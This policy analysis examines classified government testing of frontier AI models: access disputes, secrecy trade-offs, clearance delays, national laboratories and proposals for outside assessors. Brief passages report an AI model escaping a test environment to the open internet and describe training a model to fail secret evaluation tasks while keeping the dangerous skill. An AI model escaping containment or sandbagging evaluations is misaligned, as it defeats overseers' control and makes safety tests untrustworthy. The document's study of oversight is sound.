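The British center has more money and a wider choice of staff. The American system has much more secret knowledge about nuclear weapons, and probably about cyber operations, but keeps most of it outside its testing center. A well-funded private laboratory with the same access to models could do most of the kind of work AISI has published, so that work is not good evidence for the British government's 2023 claim that only governments can run national security evaluations. Tests based on secrets would be better evidence, but the public is least likely to see those tests.

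### American control over access to models

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Most of the leading developers are American, so it also depends on the goodwill of the US government, as it learned in September 2026.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

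A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had usually tested models before their release. Both can be true if American reviews used to finish early enough for AISI to test the models before release too. In that case, a slower American review would be enough to prevent AISI's pre-release testing, even without a change of policy.

The administration reversed the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access. Even an interruption this short may be long enough for a model to reach the public. AISI can still test the public version, but it can no longer warn the developer before release.

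Clearances would not have solved this problem, because the models were commercially confidential, not classified, and AISI's staff had already handled similar ones. If officials count AISI among the "other trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409, it will also get access after the US government whenever a developer gives that government early access.

### Sharing classified tests between allies

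AISI and its American counterpart have tested models together, which is stronger evidence of cooperation than a signed agreement. It is unclear whether any of those tests used secret questions. If they did, each country's rules would apply to its own material.

Reading an ally's classified material requires more than a British clearance. The British guidance says that some foreign material requires an SC or DV, and *United Kingdom Security Vetting existing clearance holders* adds that information owned by other governments has its own arrangements and controls. An AISI employee with a DV would still need American approval to read an NSA benchmark, and possibly approval for particular compartments.

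Nuclear information is more restricted. Britain and the United States have exchanged information about nuclear weapons under a treaty since 1958, so the British can see some Restricted Data. But the treaty does not give every cleared official access, and foreign nationals cannot apply for the Energy Department's Q and L clearances. If NNSA wanted British help in judging a model's answers about warheads, scientists at AWE would be much more plausible candidates than AISI's machine learning researchers.

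The two governments can avoid much of this by running separate tests and exchanging only the conclusions. If NSA found that a new model exceeded its secret cyber threshold, it could tell Britain that the model is a serious concern, and AISI and the NCSC could then test it with their own questions. Neither side would have to share its questions, and a mistake in one test would be unlikely to appear in the other.

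This works well when the results agree. When they disagree, the cause could be a badly designed task, weaker tools for the model or a real difference in what the tests measure. To find out, someone with access to both countries' secrets would have to compare the questions. A few people cleared in advance for this would be more useful than a large joint team, if each government would let them see its questions.

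## What developers, legislators and the public can learn from classified tests

Developers, legislators and scientists, like allied governments, may learn the conclusion of a classified test but not the questions and answers behind it. How much more they learn depends on their clearances and on what officials choose to release. For cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, pointed out in a June letter to the White House.

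### Who can receive a result

| Recipient | What officials can pass on | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared staff | Questions, replies and grades, if the company has a facility clearance and the staff have a need to know | The freedom to discuss the finding with most colleagues |
| Developer's uncleared safety team | A verdict, broad scores and general warning signs | The exchanges needed to reproduce the problem |
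| Other agencies | The full result, for people with the right approvals | Time, while each agency arranges access |
| Congressional committees | A closed briefing or a classified report | The chance to consult outside experts or explain the finding to voters |
| Outside scientists | An unclassified summary, or more for the few whom an agency clears and invites | Replication, and criticism from everyone else |

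Clearing a few of the developer's engineers is only a partial solution, because the fixes they request can reveal classified information. For example, a cleared engineer might learn that a model can break into one brand of industrial controller through a flaw that NSA keeps secret. The engineer can't ask the safety team to block questions about that brand, because the request would point to the flaw. Blocking questions about attacks on all industrial controllers would hide the secret, but it would also block more requests from people who defend them. NNSA accepted a similar loss of precision when it wrote its shareable list for Anthropic.

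Members of Congress do not need security clearances, though their staff do. A senator can hear that a model exceeded the secret threshold but cannot ask a university cryptographer whether the test was any good. Even access to classified information does not guarantee an answer. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other senators wrote to the administration in August about what his office called its "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Either Warner had not learned enough through classified channels, or he wanted an answer he could discuss in public.

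### A verdict without reasons

If NSA gives a model 50 secret tasks with a threshold of 25, and the model solves 28, the developer learns only that it has a covered frontier model. The model may be better at hacking than the developer thought, in which case it needs stronger safeguards. But four of the tasks may have been faulty, with a password left where the model could find it, which would make the true score 24 and the verdict wrong. Or NSA's testers may have given the model far more computing time than a criminal could afford. The developer cannot tell which, so it does not know whether to change the model or dispute the test.

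The developer could try to find the cause by trial and error. If the tasks cover eight skills and only one pushed the model over the threshold, the developer could suppress four, resubmit the model and learn from the new verdict which half contains the problem. Each verdict halves the possibilities, so the search would take three rounds, or 90 days if each review lasts 30. A real search would probably take longer, because developers cannot remove skills so cleanly and several skills may contribute. NSA would also have good reason to refuse repeated submissions, since a developer could use them to stop just below the threshold without making the model much safer.

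The closest public example is Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department, although that concerned an export control and not an NSA verdict. In an August 3 letter from the U.S. Senate (2026), the five senators, all Democrats, wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. They wrote that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but did not say who described it that way. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the controls. Anthropic evidently learned enough to negotiate, but a smaller company with fewer contacts in Washington might not have.

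The senators asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a vulnerability that a developer can repair and a capability that is unacceptable in itself. A developer might patch an isolated jailbreak in days but might have to withhold a model that has an unacceptable capability. The senators also asked whether a company would receive notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal.

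The NSA could make its verdicts more useful without revealing the tasks. In a joint cyber assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) and AISI reported how far the model got at each stage of building an attack. It did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. With a similar breakdown of a secret test, a developer would know which stage needed a safeguard.

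### The pause in CAISSI's public reports

The evidence for the June 2026 instruction to CAISI is weaker than the number of accounts suggests, because several of them appear to repeat one newspaper report. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order. The article named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal article, and Budd's letter also cites it. Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* relayed what appears to be the same account a day later. By July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* presented the halt as fact.

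Nobody has published the instruction, but it was probably real, since the Journal named an official and the White House did not deny the story. A spokeswoman said only that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The center was to continue testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

But CAISI kept publishing after the instruction. On July 17, 38 days after the Journal's article, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23. By early December, NIST had also listed a page on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported, in an article that ABC News carried in November, that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

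These later assessments all cover Chinese models. Officials may have exempted foreign models from the pause, or they may have lifted it in July, before the framework was finished. The pause may also have changed less than it seems, because the center's best-known reports before June were about Chinese models too, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Under President Biden, however, the center and its British counterpart had published a joint test of a model before its deployment. The loss to the public is therefore clearest for unreleased American models, about which the center now publishes almost nothing.

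Officials can also leave out part of a result, which is harder to notice than a missing report. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on August 13 about reports that the center had dropped its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate". Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment cannot tell whether the center withheld the result of such a test or never ran one. The assessment also does not name the American models it uses for comparison, although the GLM-5.2 assessment named GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 a week earlier.

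### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework for early access to models, but it did not release the text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). They reportedly won at least one concession. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* describes a request that developers be free to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. Three of the companies most affected by the rules thus helped shape a document that smaller competitors and customers could not read.

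The five senators sent their letter the same day, asking nine questions and requesting an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The administration does not appear to have answered publicly. On August 5, Jim Banks, a Republican senator, sent the Treasury Secretary separate questions about oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

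Groups outside Congress, on both the left and the right, also pressed for the framework's release. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter from 28 organizations, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on September 10.

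Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued several federal agencies, Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government handed over 132 pages within weeks. The group shared them with Marcus (2026), who found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

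The act's exemption for national security secrets applies only to properly classified records. The framework itself is apparently unclassified, so the government would probably need another reason to withhold it, such as protecting internal deliberations or confidential business information. A judge can review that reason. The framework still appeared to be unpublished in early December.

### The case for secrecy

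A criminal group could use a test's hacking tasks, if they were detailed, to train its own model or compare its tools. The tasks also show what the testers know. If several involved one make of satellite modem, a foreign intelligence service could infer that the NSA knows how to break into it, and could replace its own modems or start attacking other people's.

Scores carry a different risk because they rank models. An attacker without the time or skill to compare dozens of models could choose the one that government testers had rated best at writing attacks. The danger is greater in biology. A finding that one downloadable model gives accurate help with a difficult step in growing a pathogen would identify both the model and the step, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

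Low scores can be revealing too. If the US government announced that no model it had tested could carry out a certain attack, a country whose own secret model could do so would learn that it was ahead and that American defenders might not expect the attack.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to cheat. A developer that knew the tasks and the pass mark could avoid the label by training its model to fail those tasks while leaving the dangerous ability intact.

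Developers supply unreleased models voluntarily, and Executive Order 14409 requires protections for their confidential information and intellectual property. A company that expected embarrassing headlines before a launch might supply fewer models or supply them later. That risk is a reason for commercial confidentiality rather than classification, and it mostly ends once the model is on sale.

### The case against secrecy

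Nobody outside the government can repeat a secret test, so mistakes may last longer. Readers can check much more when the numbers are public, as they are in the Kimi K3 assessment. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Anyone with basic statistics can work out that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. CAISSI also disclosed that it had estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, and that the practice network had no active defenders. A careless official could reduce the same result to a one-line classified finding that Kimi K3 can take over a company's network, and only the few people cleared to read it could question it.

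A faulty benchmark is worse than one faulty result, because officials will use it again on the next model.

Secrecy also makes political influence harder to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which officials give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but the conditions for influence exist. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's director in April after four days in the job, partly because of hostility toward Anthropic, the director's former employer. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines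 trust in its oversight of AI.

The Associated Press reported that some critics feared officials would soften findings to please the industry, while Anthropic's experience suggests that a company out of favor with the government might fear harsher findings. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly enforce that rule for a document they cannot read.

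Much of this criticism is about secret rules, not secret results. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, compares the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models and evaluate them. The Act sets out these powers in published law and lets officials appoint independent experts to run the tests, whereas the American threshold rests on "criteria that no one outside can see". A government can publish who decides, what kind of evidence they use and what right of appeal exists, and still keep every test question secret. The case for withholding the August framework is therefore much weaker than the case for withholding NSA's benchmark.

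### What the published record shows

CAISSI and AISI have already published the kind of result that defenders of secrecy worry about. In July, CAISSI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, that its safeguards allowed help with cyberattacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. Six days later, the two bodies reported that Kimi K3 was even better at hacking and that its safeguards had not prevented this. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27, so a criminal who read the assessment on July 23 would have known which model to download the following week.

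No one has publicly traced an attack to any of these reports, but that is weak evidence of safety, since attackers rarely explain how they chose their tools and investigators may not find out. A better reason to think the harm was small is that the reports added little to what a competent attacker could already learn. Carnegie Mellon University had already published the benchmark of 41 tasks, and anyone could run it on a downloadable model. Defenders gained several days' warning, which was probably more useful to those with less expertise than the attackers.

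This reasoning does not apply to every test. CAISI used both public and private benchmarks, and published the scores but not the private questions. The record supports publishing scores from ordinary cyber tests. It does not show whether tasks built on secret flaws can be released safely, and it offers little reassurance about publishing detailed results in biology, where one successful misuse could do far more damage.

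The record also gives some support to the critics' claim that outsiders catch what officials miss. In August, an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna's letter. The July assessment had not mentioned such behavior. The researcher could run the test because the model was available, so the case supports outside access to models more than it supports publishing government results. But Khanna used the published assessment to question the Commerce Secretary about the model's safeguards in an open letter, which he could not have done if the result had been classified.

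Other testers could also learn from AISI's public account of its August incident, whereas a classified program might have reported such an incident only to its superiors.

### Summaries with classified annexes

The senators' request for an unclassified reply and a classified annex follows a common practice in national security reporting. Applied to a cyber test, the division might look like this:

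| Subject | Unclassified summary | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Model version, dates, tools, and whether safeguards were on | Secret details of the test system |
| Tasks | Number and broad type | The tasks and their solutions |
| Result | Range of scores and the uncertainty | Exact scores, transcripts and the threshold |
| Quality | Number of tasks thrown out as faulty | The faulty tasks |
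| Decision | Who made it and what the developer may do next | Any intelligence that affected it |

The developer could receive more detail than the public, such as results for each stage of an attack. For an unreleased model, the agency could withhold the public summary until the developer had added safeguards.

The agency decides what goes into a summary, so officials could describe a doubtful finding too confidently or leave out an awkward one. If the intelligence committees received every annex along with its summary, their cleared staff could compare the two. The staff would need some technical help, since a summary can accurately report the results of a bad test.

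### Cleared outside reviewers

Cleared scientists from outside the agency could provide that help. Three or four of them could read the tasks and a sample of the model's replies, look for faulty questions, and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supported the conclusion. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, is a precedent. It has advised the US government since 1960 and has written both classified and unclassified reports.

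Such a panel would have to be set up before it was needed, because a new member without a clearance might wait eight months or more for one. NSA, the agency under review, would control the panel's access to the tasks and check its opinion for secrets before publication, so officials could delay a critical opinion or remove the sentence that explained it. To limit NSA's influence, the panel should choose which tests to examine and be free to send an uncensored version of its opinion to the intelligence committees.

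The public would still have to trust reviewers whose evidence it could not see. A panel made up entirely of former intelligence staff would convince few critics, and specialists from AI companies would have a stake in the results. University researchers are a reasonable compromise, although many of them are foreign citizens or receive research money from AI companies. Federal research centers could also supply reviewers. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and under what legal authority. The administration could have answered that without revealing any test questions.

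### Delayed release

Much of the danger in publishing a test result is temporary. A report on an unpatched software flaw becomes far less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix, and a low score for an old model is of little interest once better models exist. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after completing it. In July 2026, AISI released cyber results that included internal tests from 2025, which were at least six months old by then. AISI did not present the delay as a security measure. The older results were still useful because they showed how quickly downloadable models were catching up.

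The normal declassification rules are much too slow for AI test results. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who cannot name an earlier date or event for declassification normally sets a date ten years away, and can choose up to 25 years for sensitive material. After ten years, an AI test would be mainly of historical interest. But because the order allows release to be tied to an earlier event, NSA could mark a result for release once the software maker had repaired the flaw or a downloadable model had matched the tested one. Someone would still need to check the document first, because the test tasks might contain other secrets.

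Delayed disclosure does not help a developer that has to decide this month whether to release a model, so the developer still needs a prompt explanation. Delay also works poorly for nuclear tests, because Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date and a correct answer about how a warhead works can still do harm after a newer model appears. For those results, review by cleared scientists is probably the most that outsiders can expect.

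## Whether national laboratories remove or add delays

Many scientists who could run or review classified AI tests already have clearances because they work at the Energy Department's national laboratories. An agency that gives them the work avoids the two longest waits, which are for clearing people and accrediting rooms. The laboratory still needs an authorized computer for the model, and any AI specialist it hires needs a clearance. Judging by average waits, an existing laboratory team could start a test within a week if its computer was ready, or in about ten weeks if it was not. A new body starting with nothing would need about 14 months.

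### What the weapons laboratories have

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Three work mainly on nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia, both in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Contractors run all three under the supervision of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

These laboratories employ weapons scientists with Q clearances, who can judge a model's answers about warheads, as well as specialists in chemical and biological threats and in computer security. They have buildings approved for classified work and classified supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. Their security offices already handle clearance requests, visitors and classified documents, so an AI test would not need a new office.

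An AI company could not easily hire people with knowledge of nuclear weapons work. That work often requires direct experience at NNSA's sites, and people may not be able to learn the skills in other industries, according to NNSA planning documents cited in GAO's *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024).

None of the three laboratories appears to publish a current count of its cleared staff, only of its total staff. Sandia National Laboratories had the equivalent of 16,320 full-time employees in September 2025, including students. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fast Facts About Los Alamos Laboratory* lists a workforce of about 18,000, of whom roughly 13,000 are employees. The best available count of clearances is from fiscal 2007, when about 9,200 people at Livermore and Sandia's California site had one, according to the Department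 of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Clearances at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratory-California* (2008). If 1% of them could have helped with an AI test, that would be 92 people, more than twice the 40 or so that CAISI's entire budget might support.

The department also has more than 90 SCIFs, the rooms for intelligence material. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Management Concerns at the Department of Energy* (2024) reports that about 43% of the SCIFs inspectors reviewed at the department's Washington headquarters had only six-month interim accreditations, which had expired. Most of these had been due for review in March 2020, four years before the inspectors checked. More than half of the rooms had gone years without a required annual self-assessment. Officials said they did not have enough staff.

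The inspectors may have reviewed only seven rooms, since all the published percentages are multiples of one-seventh. None of the rooms they reviewed was at a laboratory. The department reaccredited the other 57% in 2023 and promised to finish its corrections by the end of 2025. But the same small staff was responsible for SCIF security across the whole department, so a laboratory that wanted a new SCIF for AI testing might have to wait for them. Using an existing room carries less risk of delay.

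### Laboratories that cannot hold classified tests

Most of the other national laboratories do mainly open science, and some cannot host a classified test at all. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, nobody may create, read or store classified information on the site. A limited number of employees have clearances for work they do elsewhere, according to the laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025). Berkeley could help design an unclassified test, but its AI researchers would have to travel to another site to see a classified question.

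Several laboratories, such as Pacific Northwest in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, combine open research with classified programs. It is therefore hard to estimate how long a plan to put AI testing "in the national laboratories" will take unless the plan names a laboratory.

### AI tests at the laboratories

The best-known national laboratory test of a commercial model, apart from NNSA's work with Claude, apparently used no classified information. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether models such as GPT-4o could use vision and speech to help people with practical laboratory work. Los Alamos's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group was to lead the laboratory's side.

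A year later Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that nonexperts had used AI guidance to learn how to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, and how to purify it, a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as work with a dangerous microbe. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked, and Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research program. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) concludes that AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or bad purposes. But this short account does not give the number of participants, their success rate or the results of any comparison group without AI, so it is weaker evidence than Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no significant benefit.

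The study shows that a weapons laboratory can be useful for its lab space, biologists and experience with experiments, not only for its classified information. A private laboratory could have run a similar study, but it might have had more trouble getting access to OpenAI's unreleased voice system.

NNSA's tests of Claude probably relied on laboratory scientists too. The agency had only about 1,800 federal employees in fiscal 2022, and they mostly managed programs and supervised contractors, which employed about 55,000 people. Laboratory staff may also have worked on tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

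### What a new AI team would still need

A laboratory with thousands of cleared physicists may have few cleared people who know how to get the best performance from a language model. New specialists need Q clearances, which took about 141 days in late 2025. Laboratories have also had clearance backlogs. In fiscal 2007, NNSA's clearance office had more than 2,500 requests that it could not process, equal to about 5% of the number it handled that year.

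The laboratories cannot avoid this delay by getting AI engineers cleared in case they are needed later, a practice Berkeley's policy explicitly rules out. A permanent testing program would help because its staff would have a specific need for classified information from the day they joined.

Moving someone who already has a clearance to another site can also take longer than expected. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asks its staff to request a visit to another site, or a transfer of their clearance, at least 30 days ahead. If Los Alamos asked a cleared Berkeley researcher for help on the first day of a developer's 30-day access period, the researcher might not arrive until the period was ending.

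Foreign citizens face stricter rules at the weapons laboratories than at most other places where they might test AI. They cannot get Energy Department clearances. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) described a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea entering nonpublic areas of the three laboratories from April 2025. The ban does not cover green card holders, and the Secretary of Energy can make exceptions. Without an exception, a Chinese engineer who has no green card cannot work on site with the Los Alamos team, even to write unclassified test software. Los Alamos now includes the rule in job notices, such as *Security Specialist 1/2* (Los Alamos National Laboratory). The defense bill for fiscal 2026 contained further restrictions on access to Energy Department sites, according to The Washington Times (2025).

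Americans with a second citizenship can apply for a Q clearance. However, the second citizenship may affect whether they get SCI approval or access to the "Sigma" groups of weapon data, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*. Separate program offices decide these approvals. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warns applicants for one intelligence post that a current Q clearance does not guarantee SCI access, and that being denied it may lead to a new investigation of their existing clearance. A weapons scientist could reasonably hesitate to take that risk for a few weeks of AI testing.

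NNSA plans to spend tens of billions of dollars over two decades modernizing nuclear weapons and the sites that produce them, and AI tests would compete with that work for rooms and computer time at the laboratories. A classified supercomputer may also need preparation before it can run a commercial model. Its authorization to operate covers particular software and uses, and engineers would have to add the model, the programs that run it and perhaps new chips. Developers must also be willing to put the weights of an unreleased model on a machine they do not control.

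Pay is a smaller obstacle than at CAISI because laboratory employees work for contractors, so ordinary civil service salaries do not apply to them. But NNSA has to approve changes to pay or benefits that raise a contract's cost, and this may involve as many as nine officials or offices besides the branch that oversees contractors' staffing. NNSA aims to decide within 60 days, but it was not tracking how long decisions took when GAO examined the process. If a laboratory needed approval for an unusual salary before making an offer, the 60-day target and the 141 days for a clearance would add up to 201 days.

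A laboratory's location matters more to some job candidates than to others. Los Alamos is about 35 miles from Santa Fe, and classified work has to be done on site. Livermore is close enough to San Francisco to recruit people who already live near the AI companies, but it has to compete with those companies' salaries.

These problems have not caused a general staff shortage at the laboratories. GAO found that NNSA's contractors mostly met their staffing plans from 2018 to 2022 and lost people at about the same rate as the government. Los Alamos alone hired 2,500 people in 2023. But James Peery, then director of Sandia, said that departures were concentrated among people with three to seven years of service, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). Losing people at that stage is especially harmful to AI testing, because by then they have clearances and know both the weapons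 work and the models.

Finally, using a laboratory can add another agency that must approve the test. Suppose NSA wanted Livermore to run its secret cyber tasks on a new model. NSA would have to approve the release of the tasks, the Energy Department would have to accept them on its computer, and the developer would have to agree to transfer the model. If NSA ran the test itself, it would need only the developer's agreement. For nuclear tests, using a laboratory avoids involving a second agency, because the Energy Department owns the secrets and oversees the building, the computer and the staff.

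### A timed example

Suppose a developer offers the government a new model, and three groups start preparing a classified test on the same day:

- An existing laboratory team has clearances and a room but no authorized computer for the model.
- A similar team has the same room and computer problem but also wants to wait for a new AI specialist.
- A new body outside the Energy Department has no cleared staff, room or computer.

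The example uses the waits from earlier sections. It assumes that the room needs no construction and takes a year to accredit. It also assumes that security staff need five days to check the model's files and load them.

| Step | Existing team | Team with a new hire | New body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear people | None | 141 days | 243 days |
| Accredit a room | None | None | 365 days |
| Authorize a computer | 64 days | 64 days | 64 days, after the room |
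| Check and load the model | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Longest path | 64 + 5 = 69 days | 141 days | 365 + 64 + 5 = 434 days |
| Delay beyond the 30-day access period | 39 days | 111 days | 404 days |

Some steps can run at the same time, so the totals can be smaller than the sums of the columns. For example, investigators can check a new employee's background while engineers prepare the computer. For the team with a new hire, the model is ready on day 69, and the remaining 72 days are spent waiting for the clearance. A sensible manager would start the test without the new specialist, who could write unclassified software for it in the meantime.

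Some officials will not review a computer until its room has full approval. If they reviewed both together, the new body's total time would fall to 370 days. Its staff would have their clearances by day 243 in either case, so faster vetting would not help unless the room also became available sooner.

If all three groups had started on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the existing team could have begun testing on August 10. The other laboratory team would have had its new specialist on October 21. The new body would have begun on August 10, 2027.

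The existing team, the new hire and the new body all miss the 30-day deadline. If the laboratory authorizes a computer before any model arrives, with permission to load new models later, the existing team's total falls from 69 days to 5, which leaves 25 days for the test. The new hire still needs 141 days, and the new body still has to prepare its room first. To meet the deadline, a laboratory therefore needs to keep a suitable computer ready, in addition to having cleared people and secure buildings.

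The room accounts for the entire year's difference between the existing team and the new body. If the new body could borrow one in ten weeks, the average that four companies gave MITRE, its room and computer would be ready in 139 days. Clearances would then take the longest, at 243 days. Borrowing a laboratory's room would save the new body more than six months, even if it never used the laboratory's scientists.

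These totals are rough. The 141 days exclude the slowest tenth of cases, and none of the figures include time for SCI or Sigma approval. The 64 days are DCSA's average, but the Energy Department authorizes its own systems and may be faster or slower. A private company would also need a facility clearance. If nothing else could start until it had one, that would add 120 to 180 days and bring the new body's total to as much as 614 days.

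The comparison is also unfair to the new body in one respect, because most of its delay would occur only once. After 434 days it would be in the same position as the laboratory, and perhaps a better one if its room and computer had no other users. Creating a new body could make sense for a program meant to last ten years, though it makes little sense for testing one particular model.

### Bills for an Energy Department testing program

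Some legislators want to make the Energy Department the main tester. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made the most direct proposal in September 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the department 90 days to create a program of "standardized and classified testing". Developers that had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to take part and hand over its code, weights and training data on request. Anyone who refused, or who released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

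Executive Order 14409 does not give the government that power. The bill would also cover open models, which the August framework does not. Developers would receive a formal report of the risks found, and the program would use independent assessors with access to classified information where feasible.

The department could meet the 90-day deadline only with people who already have clearances, because a new Q clearance takes longer. The deadline could also push the department toward the weapons laboratories, whether or not their staff are the best testers of AI. The bill authorizes no money for the program, sets no time limit for testing a model, and does not make clear whether a developer would have to wait for the results before releasing one. If developers did have to wait, the developer in the example would lose 69 days of sales, and a company would have a strong interest in helping the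 department prepare its computers early.

Besides nuclear, biological and cyber risks, the bill also asks for data on models that deceive their operators or escape human control, and on harm to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. Weapons designers with Q clearances have no special knowledge of the labor market, and few tests of deception need classified information. Putting all of this work in a classified program would exclude many of the researchers who know most about it and make the results harder to check.

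When the two senators introduced the bill, White House officials were warning that AI regulation in general could slow innovation and hurt the country in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 2027.

An earlier and much more expensive proposal, the Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024, would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Most of its purposes were scientific, including new models, data sets and computers, but it also required the department to evaluate AI risks. It lapsed without becoming law. A laboratory that builds and uses advanced AI gains the staff and hardware that a tester needs, but it also gains a stake in how well AI performs.

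### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan (Iris) Liu's plan to use existing federally funded research centers as outside assessors. The weapons laboratories are such centers, but Liu's four candidates all work for the Defense Department. They are the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing and the MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon centers.

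The text of the plan, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, goes further than a review of NSA's standards. The centers would run the tests themselves:

1. The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department gives one of the centers a task order, a contract instruction to do the work.
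3. The developer gives the center access to the model, and the center tests it on an isolated system.
4. The center reports whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or is "undetermined".
5. NSA's director makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" result is a good idea because it would let the center admit that 30 days had not been enough. A tester who has to choose between yes and no can conceal a weak test by giving a clear answer.

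The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the work would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterward. It would take about 38–58 staff-years annually, with 20–30 spent on 15–30 evaluations and the rest on secure computers and writing reports. At the midpoints of these ranges, one evaluation would need a little over one staff-year, so the center would need about 13 people working on it full time to finish in 30 days. If the center ran 30 evaluations a year and each took 30 days, two or three would usually be in progress at once.

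Congress limits the Defense Department to 6,053 staff-years at its research centers, and the plan would use less than 1% of that. The centers could manage that, but they would have to take the time from other defense work unless Congress raised the limit. Liu describes the estimates as very general, because the department does not publish how it divides staff-years among its centers.

The plan accepts that an extra organization takes time. If the Defense Department wrote a new task order for every model, contracting could use up part of the 30 days before testing began. A standing order covering a year of tests could avoid this. The center would also need an authorized computer, as in the timed example, and the first-year money for hardware suggests that Liu does not assume the computers already exist.

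These assessors' independence from the government is less certain. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center works mainly for NSA, whose judgment it would be checking. A center with a different sponsor would be a better choice, which is an argument for including an Energy Department laboratory. Liu also acknowledges GAO's past concerns about research centers, such as contracts without competition and work that spreads beyond its original purpose, but treats them as problems of cost and supervision, not technical quality.

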